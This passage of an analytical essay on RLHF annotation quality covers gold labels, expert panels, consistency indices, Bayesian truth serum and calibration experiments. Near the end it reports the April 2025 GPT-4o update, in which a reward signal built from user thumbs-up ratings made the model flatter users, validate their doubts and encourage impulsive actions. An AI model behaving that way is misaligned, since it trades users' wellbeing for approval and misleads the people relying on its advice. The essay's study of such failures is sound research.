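| Passed unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then approved | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The three-quarters of questions that did not pass unchanged did not all have false answers. The reviewers also corrected faulty explanations and notation, and many of the questions they were uncertain about may be sound. Within this group, they marked about 37% of the answers in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine as incorrect. In physics and engineering, they usually could not decide.

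One question concerned a technique in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the larger model would accept if the two models were identical. The official answer was less than 100%, because hardware can introduce tiny numerical differences. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical value. The original author evidently knew the field but had answered for real hardware, while the reviewers read the question as one about theory.

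Such errors had made the models look much less accurate than they were. On questions whose wording or answer the reviewers corrected, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. The review may have exaggerated the gain, since the reviewers also looked at models' answers when deciding which questions to trust. Across the full set, accuracy rose by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model.

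Easier tests contain such mistakes too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked statistics exam questions when at most one of its AI models had given the official answer. It found two wrong official answers among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam, and none in two other exams. The method would miss any mistake that most of the models shared.

### Peers who settle disagreements

The most direct substitute for a researcher gold label is a label from a panel of specialists. Zhai and colleagues used a panel procedure that can keep one person's view from dominating from the start. Outside specialists first judged each question, its answer and its explanation separately. If a question looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and recorded their changes. Internal experts then chose one version or combined the two. If a question remained in dispute, they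 left it in the uncertain group and noted the cause and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

The reviewers attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where others could reproduce the answer. Others can rarely reproduce a preference in the same way, so a panel also needs a shared guideline. To produce gold labels for medical preferences, specialists could draft the guideline, label a small batch independently, revise the guideline where they had read it differently, and repeat with new comparisons until agreement stopped rising. Two specialists would then label each gold comparison, and a third would settle disagreements. The annotator test would exclude any comparisons still in dispute.

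A panel fails when its members share a mistake, as physicians might if they all learned a treatment that has since proved harmful. It can also be too small to settle disagreements. When two HealthBench physicians disagreed, there was usually no third vote to form a majority that could serve as the gold label.

### Answers that a test or a later event can settle

A developer can avoid relying on opinion by using cases whose outcome is known. InclusionMed built 312 diagnostic cases from the published case records of Massachusetts General Hospital. It removed the final diagnosis, the pathology findings and the experts' discussion, then checked whether a model could name the underlying disease. The same cases could test physicians who apply to be annotators, by having them choose between two answers, one with the correct diagnosis.

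These cases are only a partial test. Some physicians may remember the published report, and hospitals tend to publish unusual cases. A developer who knows the diagnosis still can't tell from it which of two correct answers explains it better to a frightened patient. Where the outcome depends on luck, a good decision can turn out badly, so the developer would need many cases to judge one annotator.

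Expert ratings and outcomes can also diverge because they measure different things. *ShiJianBench* tested AI investment advisors on simulated investors, using real Chinese fund prices from 2021 to 2026. Accurate, personalized and compliant advice did not always lead to proportionally better results. Real clients may behave differently from simulated ones, but a similar gap is plausible in medicine, where patients may ignore sound advice that is hard to follow.

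For decades, researchers who combine experts' forecasts have scored the experts on questions from their own field with known answers. In this method, called structured expert judgment, they can give more weight to experts who score well. Weighting makes sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) describes a way to check this and applies it to 49 studies. The test shuffles the answers among a panel's members many times and measures how widely the scores of these invented experts vary. If the real experts' scores vary no more than that, the best one may have been lucky. A developer could shuffle annotators' answers in the same way before deciding whom to promote.

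### Consistency as evidence of skill

For many tasks there is nothing to check an answer against. As *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out, this is often the reason people need an expert. The paper explores the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which requires no correct answers. A good judge should give different ratings to different cases and similar ratings when the same case comes back. In the version that Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested, the index is:

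index = variation between cases / variation within repeats

variation between cases = R × Σ(case average − overall average)² / (C − 1)

variation within repeats = Σ(rating − case average)² / (C × (R − 1))

C is the number of cases and R is how many times the judge rates each one. Suppose three people rate three medical answers from 1 to 10, then rate them again a few weeks later.

| Judge | Dangerous answer | Mediocre answer | Good answer | Between cases | Within repeats | Index |
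|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1, 3 | 5, 5 | 8, 8 | 18 | 0.67 | 27 |
| Careless annotator | 3, 5 | 4, 6 | 5, 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Annotator who rates by length | 8, 8 | 5, 5 | 1, 3 | 18 | 0.67 | 27 |

The physician's case averages are 2, 5 and 8, and the overall average is 5, so the variation between cases is 2 × (9 + 0 + 9)/2 = 18. The two ratings of the dangerous answer are each one point from their average, so the variation within repeats is (1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The careless annotator's index of 1 is close to what random ratings would produce.

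The third judge ranks the answers in the reverse of the physician's order, because the dangerous answer was the longest, yet gets the same index. Weiss and colleagues therefore describe a high index as necessary but not sufficient for good judgment. An annotator who consistently favoured longer answers would score very well.

They tested the index on tasks with known answers. Its ranking of people correlated with their ranking by accuracy at 0.46 among 20 students doing mental arithmetic and at 0.68 among 12 golfers. How closely each person matched the group's average also predicted accuracy well on both tasks. That second result is less reassuring for medicine, where lay annotators might all overlook the same drug interaction.

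In another test, qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk of flying in various kinds of weather. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins found no significant difference between the groups' scores on the index, and no relationship between scores and flight experience. The index may have failed to detect the pilots' expertise, or experience may not have improved their judgment of risk. Weiss and colleagues caution against treating experience as expertise.

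The index is therefore most useful for finding inconsistent specialists. Inconsistency may be common on difficult cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so it is unclear how much of the physicians' disagreement came from inconsistency.

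### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

A majority vote fails when most annotators make the same mistake and only a few know better. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a scoring rule for this situation, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score is:

score for an answer = log( actual share / predicted share )

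People earn points for giving an answer that is more common than the group predicted. They also earn points for accurate predictions.

Suppose 100 annotators with varying medical knowledge compare the two answers about salt. Sixty choose the salt substitute, and on average they expect only 10% of the group to disagree. The other 40 choose lemon and herbs because they know about potassium. They also know that many people don't, so they expect only 20% to choose as they did. The average prediction for lemon and herbs is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%, and the actual share is 40%. That answer scores log(0.40/0.14) = 1.05, while the salt substitute scores log(0.60/0.86) = −0.36. The minority's answer wins because its supporters understood the common view, while the majority did not expect theirs. (Prelec's own formula uses a slightly different average of the predictions, with nearly the same result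 here.)

The rule doesn't distinguish informed minorities from mistaken ones. If 10% of annotators believe in a useless remedy and the group predicted 3%, the rule selects the remedy. Answering honestly is the best strategy only if others do too, and annotators who share a chat room could agree to promote a particular answer. Finally, the method needs many judgments of the same comparison, which is expensive with specialists. InstructGPT had only one judgment for most of its comparisons.

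### What researchers can still judge

Researchers can see that a file is missing without knowing medicine or law. In the GDPval tests, some models promised a document and did not deliver it, or used the wrong format. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares until the researchers changed its instructions. Researcher gold labels are suitable for faults like these and for explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a required heading.

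Effort is harder to judge. GDPval's experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work for the first time, so a researcher has reason to question a verdict reached in five minutes. But an experienced accountant may spot a fatal error on the first page. A researcher who judges effort by the length of the written explanation would also favour the less efficient expert.

In a specialist field, researchers can reliably check only a small part of what matters. InclusionMed used AI to sort the 2,331 grading criteria in its five medical benchmarks by subject. About 52% concerned medical accuracy, and 35% concerned completeness, safety, or whether a clinician could act on the answer. Instruction-following and communication together made up less than 4%. A physician could match the researchers on everything the researchers are qualified to judge and still give dangerous advice.

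It would therefore make sense to split the agreement test. Researchers would write the gold labels for format and explicit instructions, specialists would write the gold labels for content, and each candidate would get a score on each set. This is difficult when annotators give only a single overall preference, because it combines the two. If a physician prefers a badly formatted answer with the correct dose to a tidy one with the wrong dose, the researchers' label should not decide whether the physician passes.

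## Whether calibration improves validity or copies researchers' taste

Specialists can't settle how cautious or blunt a chatbot should be in the way they can settle which of two drug recommendations is safer, so whoever writes the gold labels for such questions decides part of the model's character. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged aligning InstructGPT to the annotators' preferences and their own, and by proxy to OpenAI's. Customers' prompts also had some influence, although annotators couldn't see what a customer wanted an answer for. Those customers weren't representative of the public, since OpenAI had started its waiting list with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that their method can align a model to a particular group, not that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

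Whether calibration makes the data more valid therefore depends on what the data are meant to measure. If they are meant to measure the researchers' own preferences, annotators who agree more closely with the researchers produce more valid data by definition. Closer agreement may not make the data more valid if they are meant to measure what users want or what is true.

### An instruction that went too far

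InstructGPT's hedged answer about the pumpkin is a rare case in which researchers traced a model's fault to their own instruction to reward epistemic humility.

InstructGPT made another simple mistake when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises, not to the instructions. Both this explanation and the earlier one are guesses. To test the earlier one, OpenAI would have had to train a second model on comparisons from annotators who never saw the humility instruction, and the paper reports no such model.

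If the explanation is right, calibration in this case neither improved validity nor copied the researchers' taste, because the researchers counted the pumpkin answer as a mistake. The annotators had learned a short written rule that was broader than the researchers' judgment behind it. Gold labels might have worked better than the rule, since a researcher who saw the hedged answer next to a plain one would probably have chosen the plain one and explained why. But the gold set would have to include such cases, and researchers are unlikely to include them before noticing the problem.

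### Three roles for annotators

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers seldom decide what annotators' judgments are for. These judgments could extend the developers' own to cases the developers don't have time to judge. They could be evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or annotators could have authority, meaning that their decision gives developers a reason to act even if the developers think it is wrong.

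Annotators' judgments can count as evidence because of what the annotators know, or carry authority because of who they are, and each role calls for different people and different checks. Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has any authority. A group might acquire it, like a small legislature, if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to respect its decisions.

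| Role | Whom to select | How to check their work | How to combine their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Designers' gold labels, or agreement among annotators | Usually by majority |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among annotators | Usually by majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the share who gave each answer |
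| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne considers it flatly inconsistent to give annotators authority while using them to extend the designers' judgment. A developer who selects people for agreement, coaches them with worked examples and overrules them when they differ has removed the independence on which their authority depends. Asking annotators to follow both the designers' views and independent evidence is usually inconsistent too, because it gives them two standards to meet. The exception is when the designers want the annotations to track something independent of their own views. A developer who wants correct drug doses should then choose annotators who know about doses, whether or not they share the developer's other views. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For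 example, people may accept a jury's verdict both because it tracks the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random.

By this classification, OpenAI used annotators to extend the researchers' judgment in its two summarization projects and InstructGPT. Anthropic used them as evidence in its 2022 project, since it let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and chose them for the sophistication of their conversations. Coyne finds elements in both groups that don't fit the classification. OpenAI asked people applying to annotate for InstructGPT which groups' sensitive speech they could recognize, which treats them as a source of knowledge. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its annotators on Slack, which mixed the researchers' judgment into theirs.

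The criticism of OpenAI seems too strong. Under Coyne's own exception, researchers who want a model to avoid what a particular group finds offensive can look for people who know that group without being inconsistent. But the flagging test fits badly with this approach, because it could penalize those people for their knowledge.

Coyne's warning about how companies describe their data is more important. A company may select and correct annotators by its own labels, then say that its model reflects the public's values. It then appears to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with annotators who had little freedom to disagree.

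Coyne recommends collecting data separately for different qualities. The company could decide on tone itself, since the product is its own, and ask a representative sample of the public whether the model should take sides on a political controversy. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh the qualities when they conflict. Coyne acknowledges this, and points out that a single overall preference already contains such a weighting, which nobody openly chose.

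### One written standard or many personal views

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar distinction between prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines, and descriptive annotation, in which they give their own beliefs, as in a survey. Extending the designers' judgment is prescriptive, while collecting evidence about a community's views is descriptive. The match isn't exact, because prescriptive guidelines could also come from a law or a panel of citizens.

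To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups. Every annotator labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What annotators received | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
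| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Because annotators were randomly assigned their instructions, the detailed guidelines must have caused most of the 20-point rise. The short definition had no effect, and people who got it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal view. Annotators seem to fall back on their own beliefs when a standard is vague. Coyne suspects the same happens with RLHF instructions that ask for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs without specifying whose sense of these words to apply.

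The experiment measured only agreement, so it can't show that the guidelines made the labels more accurate. Röttger and colleagues think the choice between giving annotators a standard to apply and asking for their own views depends on how the data will be used. A company that moderates posts under a published policy needs annotators to apply that policy, whereas a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs the annotators' own views. The paper criticizes data that express neither one clear standard nor a meaningful range of opinion.

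An advantage of prescriptive annotation is that outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them. AI developers mostly lose this advantage because they rarely publish their instructions, and a gold label without a written reason is even harder to challenge. The drawback of descriptive annotation is that it needs many people per item. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. InstructGPT had about 40 annotators and mostly one judgment per comparison, so it could not have served as a survey of public opinion.

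### Whether there is a target

The case for calibration depends on the assumptions that there is a standard annotators should meet, that researchers know it best, and that untrained annotators deviate from it systematically.

*ImageReward* (2023), a paper on scoring AI-generated images, takes the view that people's rankings of images can reach a consensus, especially when there are objective criteria, even if individual views differ. The project tested applicants' agreement with its researchers and with other annotators, and did not hire those who scored low. Some of the consensus therefore came from turning away people who judged the images differently.

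Studies that keep all their annotators find that people partly share a standard. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI according to their own values. Features of the requests, such as a risk to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Annotators' traits, including education and politics, explained 2% on their own and 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. People were thus responding to much the same things in the requests. However, most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may reflect personal views that the questionnaires didn't measure.

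One reply is that a developer needs a target even if the public has none. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement about a failed update, notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default can't capture every preference. OpenAI still had to give the model some default personality. In such cases the target exists because somebody chose it. Calibration can help annotators apply that choice consistently, but agreement rates can't show whether it was a good one.

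A more awkward objection is that some annotators may have no preference to measure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on questions they had hardly thought about, then gave different ones when asked again. Among the extreme cases they found in preference data, one person scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm, but rated an equivalent request in different words 0. Across three pairs of requests that one researcher judged equivalent, about one in six pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

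When annotators have no view of their own, calibration could make them more consistent by giving them one. The data would be more reliable but would reflect the researchers' view.

### Screening people by their own consistency

Developers could avoid copying the researchers' taste by keeping annotators who are consistent with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this with the PluriHarms ratings and reported that 18.6% of verdicts on harm changed. They repeatedly drew five annotators at a time and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, draws from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and draws from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 prompts. Keeping only the more consistent half changed about 11% of verdicts.

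The choice of prompts also made changes likely. Li and colleagues deliberately favoured borderline requests, and 64% of the set came from the middle three of 11 levels of harm. A set of mostly clear cases would presumably have produced fewer changes.

The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues used the spread of a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm:

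inconsistency = variance of ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings, drawn at random

A value near 0 means the person rated everything in the theme alike. A value near 1 means their ratings varied as much within the theme as they did overall, which the researchers interpret as a weak or absent preference.

But requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose each theme has the same mix of mild and dangerous requests. One annotator rates every request about self-harm 90 and every request about money 20. Another rates mild requests 10 and dangerous ones 90, whatever the theme. The first annotator scores 0 and the second about 1, so screening would keep the annotator who reacts to the theme and remove the one who considers what the request asks for.

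This may help explain why the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgments. Alternatively, the measure may favour people who treat any mention of a sensitive subject as harmful. Without an outside standard for harm, we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

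The experiment shows that choosing annotators can change the content of the labels even when researchers supply no gold labels. It doesn't show that the filtered labels are more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether those labels make a better reward model. They also warn that consistency checks miss an annotator who consistently applies a different meaning, for instance by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

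### Whether researchers know the target best

If the target is a company's own policy, its researchers have an advantage because they can ask the people who wrote it. They are also responsible for the result. But annotators may defer to whoever commissions the work even when that person has no special knowledge.

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes fieldwork at two image-labeling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. People at both companies defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects.

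One client had the Sofia company label the faces in photographs by sex, age and ethnicity, and supplied seven ethnic labels, including "Caucasian", "Korean" and "Latino". There was no specific label for people from the Middle East, although nearly all the company's workers were refugees from there. The annotators found the task easy and raised no questions. The founder said that when in doubt they would follow the client, because the client's interpretation was usually the one that made sense.

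At the Buenos Aires company, a reviewer recalled a project where she had been sure she understood the instructions until the client corrected her. She concluded that she had been wrong all along. Another client let the team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, but the team still tried to guess what that client would value.

Miceli and colleagues chose firms where they expected a clear hierarchy, and studied image labelling rather than preference annotation, so these attitudes may be less common among people who compare chatbot answers. They do not consider standards harmful in themselves. Annotators with short deadlines often wanted clearer instructions and struggled without them. But they warn that profit alone may guide the standards.

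Their findings also make a lack of appeals harder to interpret, because if annotators assume that the client is right, few will appeal against even a bad gold label. On a sample of comparisons, a developer could ask annotators both which output they prefer and which one the researchers would choose. If calibration changes only the answers to the second question, annotators have learned to predict the researchers' choices without coming to share their view.

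### Comparing OpenAI's principles with public preferences

Developers can also check their standard against people they have not trained. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public preferences with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts, mostly on subjects where the best behaviour is debatable, and ranked four responses to each prompt. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.

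People agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and expressing uncertainty. People disagreed with the model mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's stated principles thus seem to have had fairly broad support among the participants, including the principle of humility that had apparently caused problems in InstructGPT. Even a popular principle can lead to bad answers when annotators apply it too widely.

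The 80% agreement is weaker evidence about the Model Spec. Developers had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so it might agree with people even where the Model Spec is unclear. OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants had to read English. The company doesn't report how often participants agreed with one another, so we don't know the highest agreement the model could have reached.

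OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest after internal review. In Coyne's terms, participants supplied evidence about public preferences but had no authority. One reasonable argument for keeping the final decision inside the company is that someone comparing four answers to one political prompt isn't considering what happens if a model gives persuasive answers to millions of people. But the procedure also lets the company set aside a public preference simply because it disagrees, and participants never got to judge the final proposals.

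### When user approval outweighed testers' doubts

Untrained people's reactions can also be a worse guide than researchers' judgments. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

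Before OpenAI launched the update, its standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who knew the Model Spec well, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user signals, began to withdraw it three days later, and has since called the launch the wrong decision.

The case supports the claim that people who know a developer's standard can notice something that users' quick reactions don't show. A flattered user may well click thumbs up even when the advice isn't good. However, none of the testers explicitly identified sycophancy in the update, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The testers were also experienced staff, not annotators who had learned to match gold labels. And companies have little reason to publish cases where testers felt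 uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine, so one failure can't show how often such unease is right.

User approval is thus not automatically a more valid standard than the researchers' judgment, because its validity depends on what people are judging. Participants in the Model Spec study compared alternatives and explained their choices, whereas ChatGPT users reacted to answers about themselves. Asking users weeks later whether the advice had helped would come closer than either to what a developer wants to know.

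### Whether training brings annotators closer to the truth

The best test of calibration would randomly assign annotators to be calibrated or not, then judge their work by a standard independent of the researchers' opinions. Such experiments on preference annotators are hard to find, if any exist. Poor reporting also makes it harder to learn from ordinary projects. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, a review of papers about datasets, found that annotator training was mentioned in only 18% of cases and feedback to annotators in 8%, although the reviewers assume that both were more common in practice.

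Clark, August and colleagues (2021) come close to testing this with a different task in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. They asked people on Mechanical Turk whether a person or a machine had written stories, news articles and recipes. Half the texts were by people and half by GPT-3, so each question had a correct answer that didn't depend on anyone's taste.

Without training, people did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's text from human text. They called about two-thirds of the texts human. In a sample of their explanations, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as grammar and style, and only 25% concerned content. Many expected machines to write badly, but GPT-3 did not. This supports the claim that untrained people can make systematic mistakes.

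The researchers then gave other people one of three short trainings. The first was written instructions on what to look for. In the second, people judged three practice texts and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each, much as OpenAI had trained its summarization annotators. The third used the same practice texts but paired each with a text from the other source. For each training, 390 participants judged five texts each. Confidence and agreement in the table are averages over the three kinds of text.

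| Training | Correct | Answers marked "definitely" | Agreement, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.03 |
| Instructions | 52% | 49% | 0.08 |
| Practice with feedback | 55% | 65% | 0.06 |
| Practice with pairs | 53% | 53% | 0.07 |

Only practice with feedback significantly improved overall accuracy, and the improvement was not significant for any single kind of text. The practice also made people much more confident. The share of "definitely" answers rose by about 14 percentage points, while accuracy rose by only five, so a developer who trusted annotators' confidence ratings would have overestimated the benefit. Agreement among annotators was also a poor guide to accuracy. It was highest, at 0.11, when people with written instructions judged stories, and they were right exactly half the time.

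The training did change what people paid attention to. After practice with feedback, half of the reasons they gave concerned content. Clark and colleagues consider this focus better suited to spotting current models, but it did not make people much more accurate.

The comparison is weakened by its untrained group, which came from an earlier round of the study, so people were not randomly assigned to training. Three practice texts are also far less than weeks of feedback, and identifying an author differs from choosing the better answer. The study therefore leaves open whether longer calibration would work, but it still shows why developers should measure accuracy separately from agreement and confidence.

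A similar experiment on preferences would be affordable. A developer could randomly calibrate half of its new annotators, then have everyone judge new comparisons for which the better answer is known, for example because the other one contains a factual error that specialists have confirmed. Suppose calibration raises accuracy from 75% to 78%. The number of judgments each group must make for an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is approximately:

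n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 0.03² ≈ 3,100

With 20 annotators in each group, that is about 160 comparisons per person. The actual number would be somewhat higher because one person's judgments tend to resemble one another.

The developer would also score both groups against researcher gold labels on a separate set of ordinary comparisons. If calibration raised both scores, annotators would have learned something true as well as something the researchers believe. If it raised only agreement with the gold labels, they would mainly have learned the researchers' preferences. Tone and style may have no outside standard, so a developer who calibrates annotators on them should describe the result as its house style.
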